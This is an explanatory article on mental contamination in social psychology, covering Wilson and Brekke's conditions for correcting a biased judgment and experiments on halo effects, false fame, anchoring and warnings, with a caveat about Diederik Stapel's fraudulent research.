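# Mental contamination and the conditions for correcting a biased judgment

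## What mental contamination is

In social psychology, mental contamination is an influence on someone's judgment, feelings or behaviour that the person does not want and either cannot see or cannot stop. The American psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the idea in their 1994 article *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, which also described what it would take to remove such an influence. The same problem arises in AI debate, a supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or model judge picks the winner. If one debater says the other is manipulating the judge, the judge has to decide whether their opinion needs correcting, and by how much.

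Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, introduce the subject with a hypothetical example. Ms Green, a partner in a prestigious law firm, is interviewing candidates for a job as an associate. She immediately dislikes one of them, a young African-American attorney named Mr Jones, who seems arrogant and less brilliant than she would like. She decides that her impression is right and argues against hiring him at a meeting of the partners, but she wonders whether his race influenced her judgment.

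Looking inward does not help her much. She finds the impression that Mr Jones is arrogant, which would feel the same whether his manner or his race produced it. She may be able to list reasons, such as a curt answer or a boast, but his race could have shaped how she heard the answer.

### The definition

Wilson and Brekke defined mental contamination as an unwanted judgment, feeling or action that results from mental processing the person is unaware of or cannot control.

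An influence is "unwanted" if it conflicts with the person's own standards. If another partner at the firm openly believed that race should count against a candidate, race would shape that partner's verdict at least as strongly as it shapes Ms Green's. The verdict would be objectionable on other grounds, but it would not be contaminated in this sense, because the partner endorses the influence. An influence can also be unwanted even when it makes a judgment more accurate. A teacher who knows that the best student in the class wrote an essay may give it a mark closer to the student's real ability, and may still want the name to play no part.

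The processing must also be unconscious or uncontrollable, but need not be both. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, point out that people may not notice what influenced them, may not notice their own response to it, or may notice both but miss the link. Ms Green knows that Mr Jones is black and that she dislikes him, but she cannot observe whether his race led to her dislike.

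An influence that a person is fully aware of can still count as mental contamination if the person cannot prevent it. Most people who see a picture of the sun, for example, cannot help silently saying "sun" to themselves, according to a PsyPost article on the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella. Naming the sun is harmless, so nobody would call it contamination. But a judge's sentence is contaminated if the judge feels disgust at the defendant, knows that the disgust is irrelevant, and still cannot keep it from lengthening the sentence.

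Clinical psychologists use "mental contamination" differently, to mean a feeling of inner dirtiness that comes without physical contact with a contaminant. Fergus, Clayson and Dolan (2018) studied this feeling in *Metacognitive Beliefs Predict Greater Mental Contamination Severity After an Evoking Source*.

### Contamination and ignorance of a rule

Many errors of judgment have a simpler cause, which is that the person does not know a rule. Someone who has never studied probability may think a stranger is more likely to be a bank clerk who plays chess than to be a bank clerk. Once they learn that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone, they can apply the rule to the next problem, on paper if necessary, and someone else can check their work. People sometimes forget to use rules they know, but teaching them a rule at least gives them a procedure to follow.

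Learning about a halo effect gives them nothing like that. A halo effect occurs when our overall opinion of a person influences our opinion of their separate traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 University of Michigan students a videotaped interview with a college teacher, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and respectful towards his classes, and the other half saw one in which he was cold and distrustful. All of them then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

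Most students who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The accent divided the warm group about evenly, while the great majority of the cold group disliked it. To check that the teacher had not simply smiled more in one version, Nisbett and Wilson played the tapes without sound to 34 further students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both. (A silent tape cannot rule out that he spoke with a lighter accent when he was being warm, so the result for the accent is a little less secure.)

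Nisbett and Wilson then asked some of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected how they had just rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not, and most still said so in conversation afterwards. Other students were asked whether these traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold teacher said the traits had made them like him less, which seems to be the reverse of what happened.

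The denials matter because the students were asked directly about the true influence and still did not find it in their own minds. A reader who knows about the halo effect is probably no better off, and will hear a likable teacher's accent as pleasant without noticing that liking the teacher made it seem so.

### Automatic processing and source confusion

Wilson and Brekke sorted cases of contamination into two kinds. One is the unwanted result of automatic processing, which is mental work that people do without intending to. The halo effect is one example. They took another, odder example from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, and the economist Bryan Caplan reprints their passage about it in *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*.

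According to a view that goes back to Descartes, a person who hears that "Jason is dishonest" first understands the statement and then decides whether to believe it. Gilbert defended a view he traced to Spinoza, that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Both views predict the same result for a listener with time to think. A tired or busy listener, however, would remain undecided about Jason on Descartes's view, but would go on believing that he is dishonest on Spinoza's. Gilbert's experiments favoured Spinoza's view, because participants whose minds he had kept busy had difficulty rejecting false statements. Believing first usually works well, since most of what people hear is true, but it produces contamination when people do not or cannot make the effort to reject a falsehood.

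The other kind is source confusion, in which a person has a real memory or feeling but is wrong about where it came from. The standard demonstration is the false-fame experiment that Larry Jacoby and three colleagues published in 1989, which Bjork and Bjork (2003) describe in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*. Participants read aloud a list of nonfamous names, such as "Sebastian Weisdorf", supposedly as a test of pronunciation. Either immediately or a day later, they judged whether each name on a longer list was famous. This list mixed some of the earlier names with new nonfamous names and the names of moderately famous people. The experimenters reminded participants beforehand that every name in the pronunciation task was nonfamous, so anyone who remembered reading a name there could reject it with certainty.

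| When participants judged fame | Nonfamous names read earlier, called famous | New nonfamous names, called famous |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12% | 21% |
| After 24 hours | 16% | 8% |

On the immediate test, participants were less likely to make the mistake with names they had read than with names they hadn't, but a day later they were twice as likely to. Jacoby's explanation was that a name's familiarity lasts overnight while the memory of reading it mostly does not, so participants attributed the familiarity to fame. Errors were infrequent, and the rate for names they had read rose only slightly between the two tests, from 12% to 16%. The comparison within each row is more informative, because participants tested on different days may have differed in how readily they called any name famous.

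A companion study supports the explanation by separating familiarity from recollection. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had half of their 64 participants read names while listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. In this experiment half the names on the first list were famous, so recognising a name did not indicate whether it was famous. The distracted participants later recognised 39% of the nonfamous names they had read, against 60% for participants who had read them undisturbed. Yet both groups called 25% of these names famous, compared with 13% or 14% of new nonfamous names, so distraction had damaged the memory of reading a name but not its familiarity.

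Bjork and Bjork got a similar result by interfering with memory in another way. Their experimenter pretended to have shown some participants the wrong list and asked them to forget it. Those participants later called 52% of the list's nonfamous names famous, compared with 36% for participants asked to remember it. The two groups called similar shares of new names famous (21% and 19%). The same confusion can benefit a product. In *Know the name, forget the exposure*, people who had heard made-up brand names just once sometimes thought a day later that the brands existed.

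### Priming, anchors, assimilation and contrast

Experimenters who study contamination often introduce the influence themselves, with a prime or an anchor. A prime exposes someone to an idea beforehand so that it comes to mind more easily. A person who has just read several words about kindness, for example, will tend to rate a stranger as kinder. An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself, even when it is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants got a number from a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below it, and then guessed the percentage. Those who got a low number guessed substantially lower than those who got a high one.

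In both cases the judgment shifts towards whatever influences it, which psychologists call assimilation. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) suggest that an anchor may simply be a primed number. People would then shift their estimates towards it much as they shift their impression of a stranger towards a primed trait.

Contrast is a shift the other way. A light suitcase feels even lighter to someone who has just put down a heavy one. Contrast can also appear when people notice a prime. Econlib (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's description of people who realise that kind thoughts are on their minds for an arbitrary reason and then rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. The person with the suitcases wasn't trying to correct a judgment, so a contrast effect alone doesn't prove that someone tried to correct one.

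### Why it takes a comparison to see contamination

Participants in these experiments could hardly have found the effect by inspecting their own answers. The experimenters found it by comparing judgments made with and without the influence. Nisbett and Wilson compared two groups of students. Jacoby and his colleagues compared two sets of names, and swapped the sets between participants so that names that were old for some were new for others.

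Wilson, Houston and their colleagues used a comparison of this kind to check what people report about themselves. They gave students a supposed identification number, always between 1928 and 1935, and had them check something about it, such as the colour of the ink. The students then estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Afterwards, 79% of those given a number said it had not affected their estimate. This 79% guessed 322 physicians on average, compared with 221 for students who were given no number.

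The 79% were a self-selected group, but the selection should have worked against the finding, because students who reported more influence also tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of 0.30). Some students might have been partly aware of the anchor's effect on them. Wilson and colleagues suggest instead that students who noticed their estimate was high could have inferred that the number had raised it.

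They also acknowledge that some of the 79% may have been aware of the effect. Psychologists have long argued over what evidence would show that an influence is unconscious, and *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) traces the dispute back two hundred years. But the comparison with the control group shows that the number raised the students' estimates, whether or not they were aware of it.

Even so, the comparison cannot show whether the number affected any one student's guess, because the gap of about a hundred physicians is an average. A student who guessed 300 might have guessed 200 without the number, or might have guessed 300 anyway, and neither the student nor the experimenter can tell which.

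Ms Green is in the same position with Mr Jones. To test her verdict, she would need to have met a white candidate who gave the same answers in the same manner, without having met Mr Jones first. Her firm might find a pattern across several hundred of her interviews, but neither the firm nor Ms Green would know whether she was biased in this one. She therefore doesn't know which way the influence moved her or how far, and Wilson and Brekke thought a successful correction requires that knowledge.

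## The conditions a successful correction must meet

Wilson and Brekke list the conditions a person must meet together to keep an unwanted influence out of a judgment. In Wilson and colleagues' restatement, the person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and magnitude, and have enough control over the response to change it. Ms Green suspects a bias, wants to be fair, and can vote as she pleases, so she lacks only knowledge of the bias's direction and magnitude.

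In a passage of the 1994 article that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Wilson and Brekke describe studies in which experimenters warned people about a bias or drew their attention to it. In some studies the bias disappeared, but in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. These mixed results make more sense if people in different studies failed to meet different conditions on the list.

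### Awareness and motivation

Someone who is unaware of a bias doesn't correct for it, so all of it stays in the judgment. Knowing that people are prone to the bias may not help. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a review for clinicians, points out that physicians who know that biases can affect clinical judgment may still not believe that they are vulnerable themselves. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites an earlier argument that decision makers may not see their own fallibility until they are confronted with it.

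People can also believe a judgment is biased when it isn't. Such a belief doesn't meet Wilson and Brekke's condition of being aware that a bias has actually occurred, but the person holding it cannot tell the difference. If they correct for the supposed bias, they will bias a judgment that was sound.

A person who is aware of a bias but doesn't want to correct it also remains fully biased. Their reluctance may come from the effort correction takes rather than from cynicism. Croskerry and colleagues note that people find it easier to bolster their existing beliefs than to look for new ones.

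However, strong motivation cannot make up for the other conditions, because people who try harder may still not know what to change. *Biases and Implicit Knowledge* (2013), by the economist Tom Cunningham, cites a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth, who knew of no replicated study in which higher incentives alone had made violations of rationality disappear.

### Direction and size

Driving in fog involves a bias that many people misunderstand. Fog makes cars look farther away than they are. A study cited in Cunningham's *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making* (2015) found an average overestimate of about 60%, so a car 50 metres ahead would look 80 metres away. When Cunningham asked 40 people online how fog affects the apparent distance of cars, half said it makes them seem farther away, 37% said it makes no difference, and 13% said it makes them seem closer.

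Suppose these people drove in fog and acted on their answers. Those who think fog makes cars seem closer would correct in the wrong direction, adding distance to an estimate that was already too long. Those who think it makes no difference would not correct at all. The other half know the direction, but Cunningham didn't ask them about the size. A driver who took 10 metres off the apparent 80 would undercorrect and still overestimate the distance by 20 metres. A driver who took off 50 would overcorrect and place the car at 30 metres, which is the safer mistake on a road. The survey was tiny, but it shows that people can disagree about the direction of a bias they have probably all experienced.

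A dramatic experience can supply awareness of a bias, motivation to correct it and the direction of the correction, but not its size. Croskerry and colleagues describe a physician who diagnoses a headache as benign, after which the patient dies of bleeding around the brain. They suggest that this might change how the physician approaches headaches for years. The change may well be for the better, but the physician cannot learn from one death how many future headache patients should have a brain scan, and could easily be shaken enough to order far too many.

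### Control over the response

A person who knows all this may not be able to correct the judgment. Croskerry and colleagues, citing Wilson and Brekke, say that a clinician may know that a situation invites bias and still be unable to give up a biased conviction. Gilbert's busy participants similarly lacked the spare attention to reject statements they had reason to think false. When control is the only condition missing, people usually correct too little or not at all.

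How much control a person has depends on what they are trying to change. Ms Green can easily raise a score on an interview form, but she cannot decide to stop disliking Mr Jones. Wilson and Brekke's condition is about control over the response, so she could meet it for the score even if she still disliked him.

People sometimes seem to have everything they need to correct a bias. Seeing someone else perform well tends to lower people's opinion of their own ability, even when the other performance is irrelevant. Wilson and colleagues describe experiments by Gilbert, Giesler and Morris in which people who realised that the comparison was irrelevant, and had attention to spare, corrected for it adequately. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people can do this because they know they compare themselves with others, whereas few imagine that an irrelevant number could affect their estimates.

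### How accurate the estimate of the bias must be

Nobody knows the exact size of their own bias, so a correction has to rely on an estimate. Simple arithmetic shows how good that estimate must be to be worth using. The following example is invented, and its numbers and formulas do not come from Wilson and Brekke.

Suppose a teacher's fondness for a student adds b marks to an essay that deserves v, so the teacher's first judgment is v + b. The teacher estimates the bias and subtracts that estimate, e, which leaves an error of b − e. Suppose also that teachers' estimates are right on average, with a standard error of s. The mean squared error is then b² if teachers do nothing and s² if they subtract their estimates in full. Full correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only if s is smaller than the size of b.

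Suppose a bias shifts teachers' grades by 10 marks, and s is the root-mean-square error in the teachers' estimates of that bias. If s is 6, full correction cuts the mean squared error of the grades from 100 to 36. If s is 12, full correction raises it to 144, so the grades would have been more accurate without correction.

Squaring affects the second result by giving large errors extra weight. If the estimates follow a bell curve with s = 12, about six teachers in ten end up closer to the right mark than they began. The rest are evenly split between those who correct in the wrong direction and those who overcorrect by more than the original bias. The average unsquared error falls only from 10 marks to about 9.6. So whether correction was worthwhile depends partly on how much worse a 20-mark error is than two 10-mark errors.

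Teachers can correct more accurately by subtracting only part of their estimate of the bias. Subtracting a fraction k of it leaves (1 − k)b of the bias in place but shrinks the random error from s to ks. The mean squared error is then (1 − k)²b² + k²s², which is smallest when k = b²/(b² + s²).

| Standard error of the estimate (s) | Error with no correction | Error with full correction | Best fraction to subtract | Error with best fraction |
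|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 36 | 74% | 26 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 12 | 100 | 144 | 41% | 59 |

*Mean squared errors for a bias of 10 marks.*

Undercorrection is therefore not always a sign of poor judgment. With s = 6 and a bell curve, a teacher who subtracted the best fraction of the estimate would undercorrect nearly three-quarters of the time, but would be more accurate on average than one who subtracted all of it.

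The best fraction depends on b and s, but a teacher who doesn't know b, and so can't simply subtract it, will rarely know how far off their estimate tends to be. A rough idea of the best fraction may be enough, because any correction less than twice the best one is better than none. With s = 12, this means any fraction below 82%. A cautious correction is therefore fairly safe if the estimates are right on average. If teachers tend to get the direction wrong, or if there is no bias, even a small correction makes the marks worse on average.

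### Why reflection cannot recover what intuition used

Cunningham's model shows why even someone who reasons perfectly can fail to find the size of a bias by thinking hard about it.

The model divides the mind into an automatic system and a reflective one. The automatic system contains what a person has learned from long experience about which features go with which values, for example that blurry objects tend to be far away. But it responds only to a case's surface features. The reflective system has access to further facts, such as that today is foggy, but it receives only the automatic system's overall estimate, not the learned associations behind it.

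Let v be the unknown quantity, x all the information about the case, s(x) its surface features (s here is not the standard error above), and α the learned associations. The automatic estimate, E₁ = E[v | s(x), α], is the expected value of v given the surface features and the associations. The reflective estimate, E₂ = E[v | x, E₁], uses all the information about the case and the automatic estimate. Someone who could see both x and α would estimate E[v | x, α]. Cunningham defines the bias in reflective judgment as the gap between E₂ and this ideal estimate.

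Cunningham's 2013 version uses a baseball card auction to explain the problem. A bidder attends with a sister who knows what every card is worth but cannot recognise a fake. The bidder can recognise fakes but doesn't know the prices as well. The sister looks at each packet of cards and names one price for the whole packet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a packet holds two cards. The bidder expects each to be worth about $10 and is equally unsure about both. The sister says the packet is worth $30, but the bidder can see that one card is a worthless fake. The bidder needs to subtract the value she gave the fake, but cannot tell which card accounts for the extra $10 above the expected $20. The sensible guess is to split the extra $10 evenly, subtract $15 for the fake, and value the packet at $15.

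If the sister had priced the fake at $20, the real card is worth $10 and the bidder has undercorrected by $5. If she had priced the fake at $10, the real card is worth $20 and the bidder has overcorrected by $5. The bidder reasoned correctly in both cases. More generally, people in Cunningham's model undercorrect when an association is stronger than they expect, as drivers do when they don't realise how much their sense of distance depends on blur.

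The problem arises because the bidder can't use their knowledge of fakes without the sister's knowledge of prices. If the sister knew both the prices and the fakes for players from A to M, and the bidder knew both for N to Z, they could each value their own half and add the results, and there would be no bias.

A comparison can supply the missing information. If the sister also priced the packet without the fake, the bidder could work out how much she had allowed for it. Similarly, Cunningham suggests visiting an apartment on a sunny day and a cloudy day to find out how much the weather adds to its appeal. According to the 2013 paper, someone who views many houses may gradually notice that sunshine improves their impressions and learn to discount it.

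Cunningham cites some evidence that comparisons help. In a 1998 study by Christopher Hsee, people offered more for 7 ounces of ice cream in a 5-ounce cup than for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup when they valued the servings separately, but offered more for the 8 ounces when they valued the two together. This fits the model, but it isn't a very demanding test, because people with both cups in front of them could see which held more ice cream without learning anything about their own intuitions.

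Cunningham also expects a bias to disappear if someone tells people exactly which associations their intuitions use. As an example, the 2015 paper quotes an Airbus training manual that warns pilots that flying in fog, haze or light rain usually creates an illusion of being too high. But the quoted warning gives only the direction of the illusion, so a pilot who believes it still has to find out how high the aircraft really is.

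### Caplan's objection

After quoting Wilson and Brekke's summary of the mixed results, Caplan remarks that economists would be more inclined to see a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of rationality. He doesn't explain why, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Sensible people with imperfect information will sometimes correct too little and sometimes too much. If they always corrected too little, they could improve by correcting more, so a consistent error in one direction would look less rational than a mixture.

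Cunningham's model partly supports this. The bidder makes the best possible use of the information but still errs in both directions, with an average error of zero. Finding a mixture of errors therefore does not show that people are reasoning badly.

But errors that cancel across people still make individual judgments inaccurate. In the essay example with s = 12, the teachers' corrections and final marks are right on average, but the mean squared error rises from 100 before correction to 144 after it. If a hundred teachers independently marked the same essay, the average of their marks would be very accurate. But a student usually gets one mark from one teacher, just as Mr Jones gets one verdict from Ms Green.

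Errors can also cancel across situations without making the individual judgments any more accurate. Cunningham's model implies that people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them in clear air, and the 2015 paper cites an earlier study that found both errors. A driver's errors might average out over a year, but in fog the car ahead would still be closer than it looked.

The mixed results are also weaker evidence for rationality than they seem, because they come from studies of different biases. Wilson and colleagues note that people who are aware of a prime often correct too far, whereas people who are aware of an anchor barely correct. Pooled together, such studies show errors in both directions, although the participants in each kind of study mostly erred in one. They could have improved by correcting less for primes and more for anchors, and Caplan argues that rational people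 would already have made such easy improvements.

### Adjustment and recomputation

So far, correction has meant adjustment, in which a person shifts a finished judgment to counter the presumed influence. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes this from recomputation, in which a person sets the inappropriate information aside and forms the judgment again. To adjust, a person needs an idea of the influence's direction and strength. Recomputation works without one, but only if the person has other information that the influence has not affected.

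The false-fame experiments show how recomputation might work. Strack and colleagues cite a study in which Jacoby and his colleagues found that participants made fewer false-fame errors when asked whether they recognised each name before being asked whether it was famous. Someone who recognises "Sebastian Weisdorf" from the first list can set the familiarity aside and judge his fame by what else they know about him, without estimating how much the familiarity affected their judgment.

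Ms Green would find this harder because Mr Jones's race may already have biased her memories of the interview. If she went back over it in her mind, she might reach the same verdict and feel surer of it. She would have a better starting point if she marked a writing sample without knowing who wrote it.

It is hard to tell from a single corrected judgment which method someone used, so Strack and colleagues suggest looking at related judgments. Recomputation changes the person's underlying impression and should therefore change every judgment based on it, whereas adjustment changes only the answer. If Ms Green raises her rating of Mr Jones's ability to allow for possible bias, she may still think he is arrogant and may later decide not to put him in front of clients. Strack and colleagues mention early evidence for this pattern from one unpublished student thesis.

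An adjustment can therefore satisfy all of Wilson and Brekke's conditions and still be incomplete. Ms Green might know exactly how many points to add to one rating of Mr Jones and add them, but leave the same bias in every other opinion she has of him.

### Whether the conditions are strictly necessary

The conditions are best understood as what a person needs to adjust a judgment deliberately and reliably. Wilson and colleagues write that people must meet them to avoid a contaminated judgment, which is too strong if taken literally, because a person can end up with an unbiased judgment in other ways. Recomputing a judgment, for example, doesn't require knowing the size of the bias.

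A biased judgment can also be corrected by luck. The teacher who likes a student too much may be in a bad mood while marking, and the mood may take off the ten marks that the liking added. The mark is then correct, but the teacher met none of the conditions except control and has no reason to expect the same luck with the next essay.

A practised habit is more dependable. A driver who always assumes a car in fog is much closer than it looks may judge the distance about right without thinking about bias. But the driver must first have learned, from experience or an instructor, how large the allowance should be. With the habit in place, the driver no longer needs to know the size of the bias, but an allowance learned in light haze will be wrong in thick fog.

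Finally, some people have no bias to correct. Wilson and colleagues had 116 students draw a slip of paper from a bag, supposedly at random. In the groups that received a number, it was always 1,930. The students then estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. The number raised the estimates overall, but it did not affect students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the question. Wilson and colleagues presume that these students remembered an answer they believed correct. If so, they didn't need to know about anchoring to avoid its effect.

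## Experiments that supply some of the conditions and not others

An experimenter can offer participants a prize to motivate them to correct a bias, or tell them the direction of the bias, and then measure how much bias remains. Awareness is harder to supply, because participants have to accept that the bias has affected this particular judgment, not just that such biases exist.

### How people notice an influence

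Psychologists had studied closely how people correct for a contaminating influence, but Mussweiler and Neumann (2000), in *Sources of Mental Contamination*, pointed out that little was known about how people detect one. They proposed treating detection as a case of source monitoring, the process of working out where a thought or memory came from.

The idea comes from memory research. In *Something in the Way You Primed Me*, Santos, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2017) summarise the view that thoughts, images and feelings come to mind without a label naming their source. People infer the source from the qualities of the thought, such as how detailed it is, and from how well it fits with what else they know. Someone with a vivid memory of talking to Mark Twain will conclude that it was a dream, because Twain died before they were born. If they dream about talking to a neighbour, they may later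 take the conversation for a real one, because nothing they know rules it out.

Mussweiler and Neumann suggested that contamination is more likely when the source of the influence resembles the source of the thoughts that belong in the judgment. Suppose a colleague tells Ms Green before the interview that Mr Jones is arrogant. If the word occurs to her later, she has a fair chance of remembering that it came from her colleague. But if the word comes from a stereotype she absorbed long ago, it will occur to her much as her own observations of Mr Jones do, and she'll have less reason to suspect it.

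People can sometimes reject a contaminating thought without finding its source. In earlier work by Santos and her colleagues, almost nobody described computer programmers as friendly, but a large majority did after an unrelated language task had primed the idea of friendliness. For the 2017 experiments, they primed traits subliminally, showing each word for 80 milliseconds before covering it with a string of letters, so participants could not identify the source. Participants still used the primed traits to describe the group.

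This effect disappeared when participants had recalled their stereotype of the group just before the priming. It came back when they thought this earlier recall was a poor guide to their beliefs. Participants apparently compared what came to mind with what they had recently thought and dropped whatever didn't fit, although some may have just repeated themselves. Either way, this protection requires an opinion formed before the influence, and Ms Green had no opinion of Mr Jones before she met him. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the pilot experiment had only 80 students in four groups.

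### The bias blind spot

People who ask themselves whether they are biased tend to conclude that they aren't. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) argues that people readily see bias in others while denying it in themselves, and calls this the bias blind spot.

They trace it partly to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. People with this conviction expect other reasonable people who have the same information to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they look for the cause in the other person, and bias is an obvious candidate.

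The blind spot also comes from people's trust in their own introspection. People who look inward for a bias, as Ms Green did, usually find only reasons for their judgment that seem sound, which reassures them. But they give much less weight to someone else's report of looking inward and finding no bias.

Pronin and colleagues argue that the blind spot is more than a form of vanity. If they are right, a modest person who carefully examines their own mind can still have it, and the examination may even make them more confident.

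In anchoring experiments by Wilson and colleagues, participants rated how much a number had influenced their own estimate and other people's. On the nine-point scale, 5 meant no effect and higher ratings meant that the number had raised the estimate. In the experiment with identification numbers, the average rating was 5.22 for themselves and 5.43 for others.

In another experiment, students copied numbers around 4,500, supposedly for a study of handwriting, and then estimated how many current students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. They gave themselves an average rating of 5.15 and others 5.74. Of these students, 86% said the numbers had not affected them at all. But among them, those who had copied five pages of numbers guessed 3,110 cases on average, compared with 1,402 for those who had copied one page.

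Each participant was also one of the "others" the rest rated, so the two averages should have matched if participants had judged themselves and others equally well. The gaps are small, however, and all four averages are close to 5, so participants thought they were only slightly less affected than other people and didn't think anybody was affected much.

### A blunt warning and a conditional one

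An experimenter can warn people about a bias they might not notice themselves. *The smell of bias* (Stapel, Martin and Schwarz, 1998) compared two kinds of warning in three studies with a total of 333 undergraduates. The blunt warning told participants that the context was biasing their judgments and asked them to correct for it, without identifying the influence. The conditional warning asked them to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them.

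Participants given the blunt warning corrected their judgments in every condition. Those given the conditional warning corrected theirs when the source of the bias was conspicuous, but not when it was subtle.

The source-monitoring account would predict this result. The conditional warning left participants to detect the bias themselves, which they could do only when its source was easy to see. Participants given the blunt warning did not have to detect the bias, but they also could not tell whether the warning was true, so the same warning might well lead people to "correct" a sound judgment.

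The first author of the paper was Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data. Three committees, one for each university where he had worked, investigated his publications. In a letter to *The Psychologist*, they counted 55 fraudulent papers and another 10 with serious evidence of fraud.

*The smell of bias* dates from Stapel's years in Amsterdam. The Drenth Committee examined 32 publications from that period, including this one, and found evidence of fraud in seven others, according to the final report of the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees (2012). Stapel admitted fraud in work he did elsewhere, but said through his lawyer that he remembered none from Amsterdam.

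A paper's absence from the Drenth Committee's list does not establish that its data are genuine. The committee had no original data or research materials for any of the 32 publications, so it could only look for suspicious or very improbable results in the published text. It graded its suspicions as none, negligible, slight, fairly strong or strong, and listed a paper only if it reached one of the top two grades. The list would therefore omit a paper about which the committee had slight suspicions, or one whose invented numbers looked realistic.

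Stapel's other work on the subject also has problems. One of the seven listed papers is a 1999 article by Stapel and Koomen about correction in judgments of people. The committee found misreported statistics in it and strong signs that the data from supposedly separate participants were not independent. The Noort Committee, which covered Stapel's later years, established fraud in a 2009 article on whether people correct their judgments when they are aware of a prime. Stapel also admitted that, in his research in general, he had been careless and had shown data in their best light.

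*The smell of bias* had two other authors, and nobody has shown that its results are false. But until there is independent evidence for them, they are best treated as a plausible hypothesis. The experiments by Wilson and colleagues are a safer guide to what a warning does.

### A prize for accuracy

Wilson and colleagues designed Studies 4 and 5 of the 1996 article, both anchoring experiments, to supply the conditions their earlier participants had lacked. Study 4 dealt with motivation and involved 58 students in a social psychology class who said they knew little about how many physicians there were in Charlottesville, where the University of Virginia is.

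Participants again estimated the number of physicians in the local phone book, half after comparing it with an identification number of about 1,930 and half without seeing any number.

The experimenters offered all the students a prize, dinner for two at a local restaurant, for the most accurate answer to one question. For some students this was the question about physicians, and for the rest it was a later question about how many varieties of rice are grown in the world. All the students were therefore competing for a prize, but only the first group had a special reason to be accurate about physicians.

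The anchor raised estimates strongly, and the prize did not detectably weaken this effect. Students competing for the prize on the physicians question did give higher estimates, whether or not they had seen an anchor. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these students thought harder and decided that their first guesses were too low. If so, they were motivated and made an effort to answer well, but the anchor still influenced their estimates.

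The prize also changed how much students thought the anchor had influenced them. Among those who saw the anchor, students competing on the rice question rated its influence on themselves at 5.75 and on others at 5.33, an exception to the usual tendency to see others as more biased. Students competing on the physicians question rated its influence on themselves at 5.18 and on others at 5.63. They seem to have taken their own effort as a sign that the anchor had not affected them much, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that it had affected them less than the others who saw it.

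Study 4 had about 15 students in each of four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the prize, and only about two dozen students gave the ratings. But Wilson and colleagues mention that Chapman and Johnson, working at the same time, also found that money did not change the size of anchoring effects.

### Warnings that give the direction but not the size

Study 5 used warnings instead of a prize. The participants were 408 students who again knew little about the number of physicians. A control group saw no anchor. The others received an identification number, compared it with the number of physicians, and gave their own estimate. They were split into eight groups, one of which got no warning while the other seven each got a different one.

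The vaguest warning was that a number in people's heads can influence their answers to later questions, and that participants should take care to avoid this. A second warning added the false claim that large numbers lower later estimates. The other five included the correct claim, that large numbers raise them. Four of these five also named the identification number as a possible influence. These four differed in when participants read them: before receiving the number, after copying it down, after comparing it with the number of physicians, or after giving an estimate, which they could then revise.

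None of the warnings removed the effect. All eight groups that saw an anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, and in pairwise comparisons the eight groups did not differ significantly from one another.

| What participants had seen | Average estimate of physicians |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Anchor, with a false warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| Anchor, with a correct general warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 |
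| Anchor, with a correct warning that also named the identification number | 539 |
| Anchor, with the same warning after copying the number | 501 |
| Anchor, before a warning that came after the estimate | 745 |

The warnings did make some difference. In a comparison that specifically tested direction, participants with the false warning gave significantly higher estimates than the three groups that read a correct warning before comparing the anchor with the number of physicians. The group that gave an estimate before its warning also lowered it significantly from 745 afterward, but not by enough.

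A rough calculation suggests that the early, correct warnings removed a little under half of the bias. If participants would guess 745 physicians without a warning and 219 without an anchor, the bias is about 530. The three groups given these warnings averaged about 510, which leaves a bias of about 290. The true share could be quite different, because a few very high guesses can pull these averages up. The estimates were so skewed that Wilson and colleagues ran their statistical tests on the logarithms.

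Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that even this partial correction may not have been genuine. Participants sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. Someone who has just read that anchors lower estimates might feel obliged to give a higher number. Wilson and colleagues doubt that this happened, because the answers were anonymous, but people may go along with a request even if nobody will check. The remaining bias is harder to explain this way, because the experimenters had asked participants not to let the anchor affect them, and a participant eager to please would have tried to remove all of its influence.

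Participants had no means of checking the false warning. Their estimates were already too high, and anyone who followed the warning would have raised them further. Participants seem to have taken the direction of their correction from the experimenter, whether or not it was right.

Wilson and colleagues attribute the failure of the correct warnings to the one condition the warnings left unmet. Participants knew that anchors raise estimates, but not by how much, so they had to rely on their own beliefs about how susceptible they were. They greatly underestimated the influence. The average rating for influence on oneself was 5.23, barely above "no effect". Even participants who reported no effect on themselves gave estimates averaging 365 physicians, compared with 219 in the control group.

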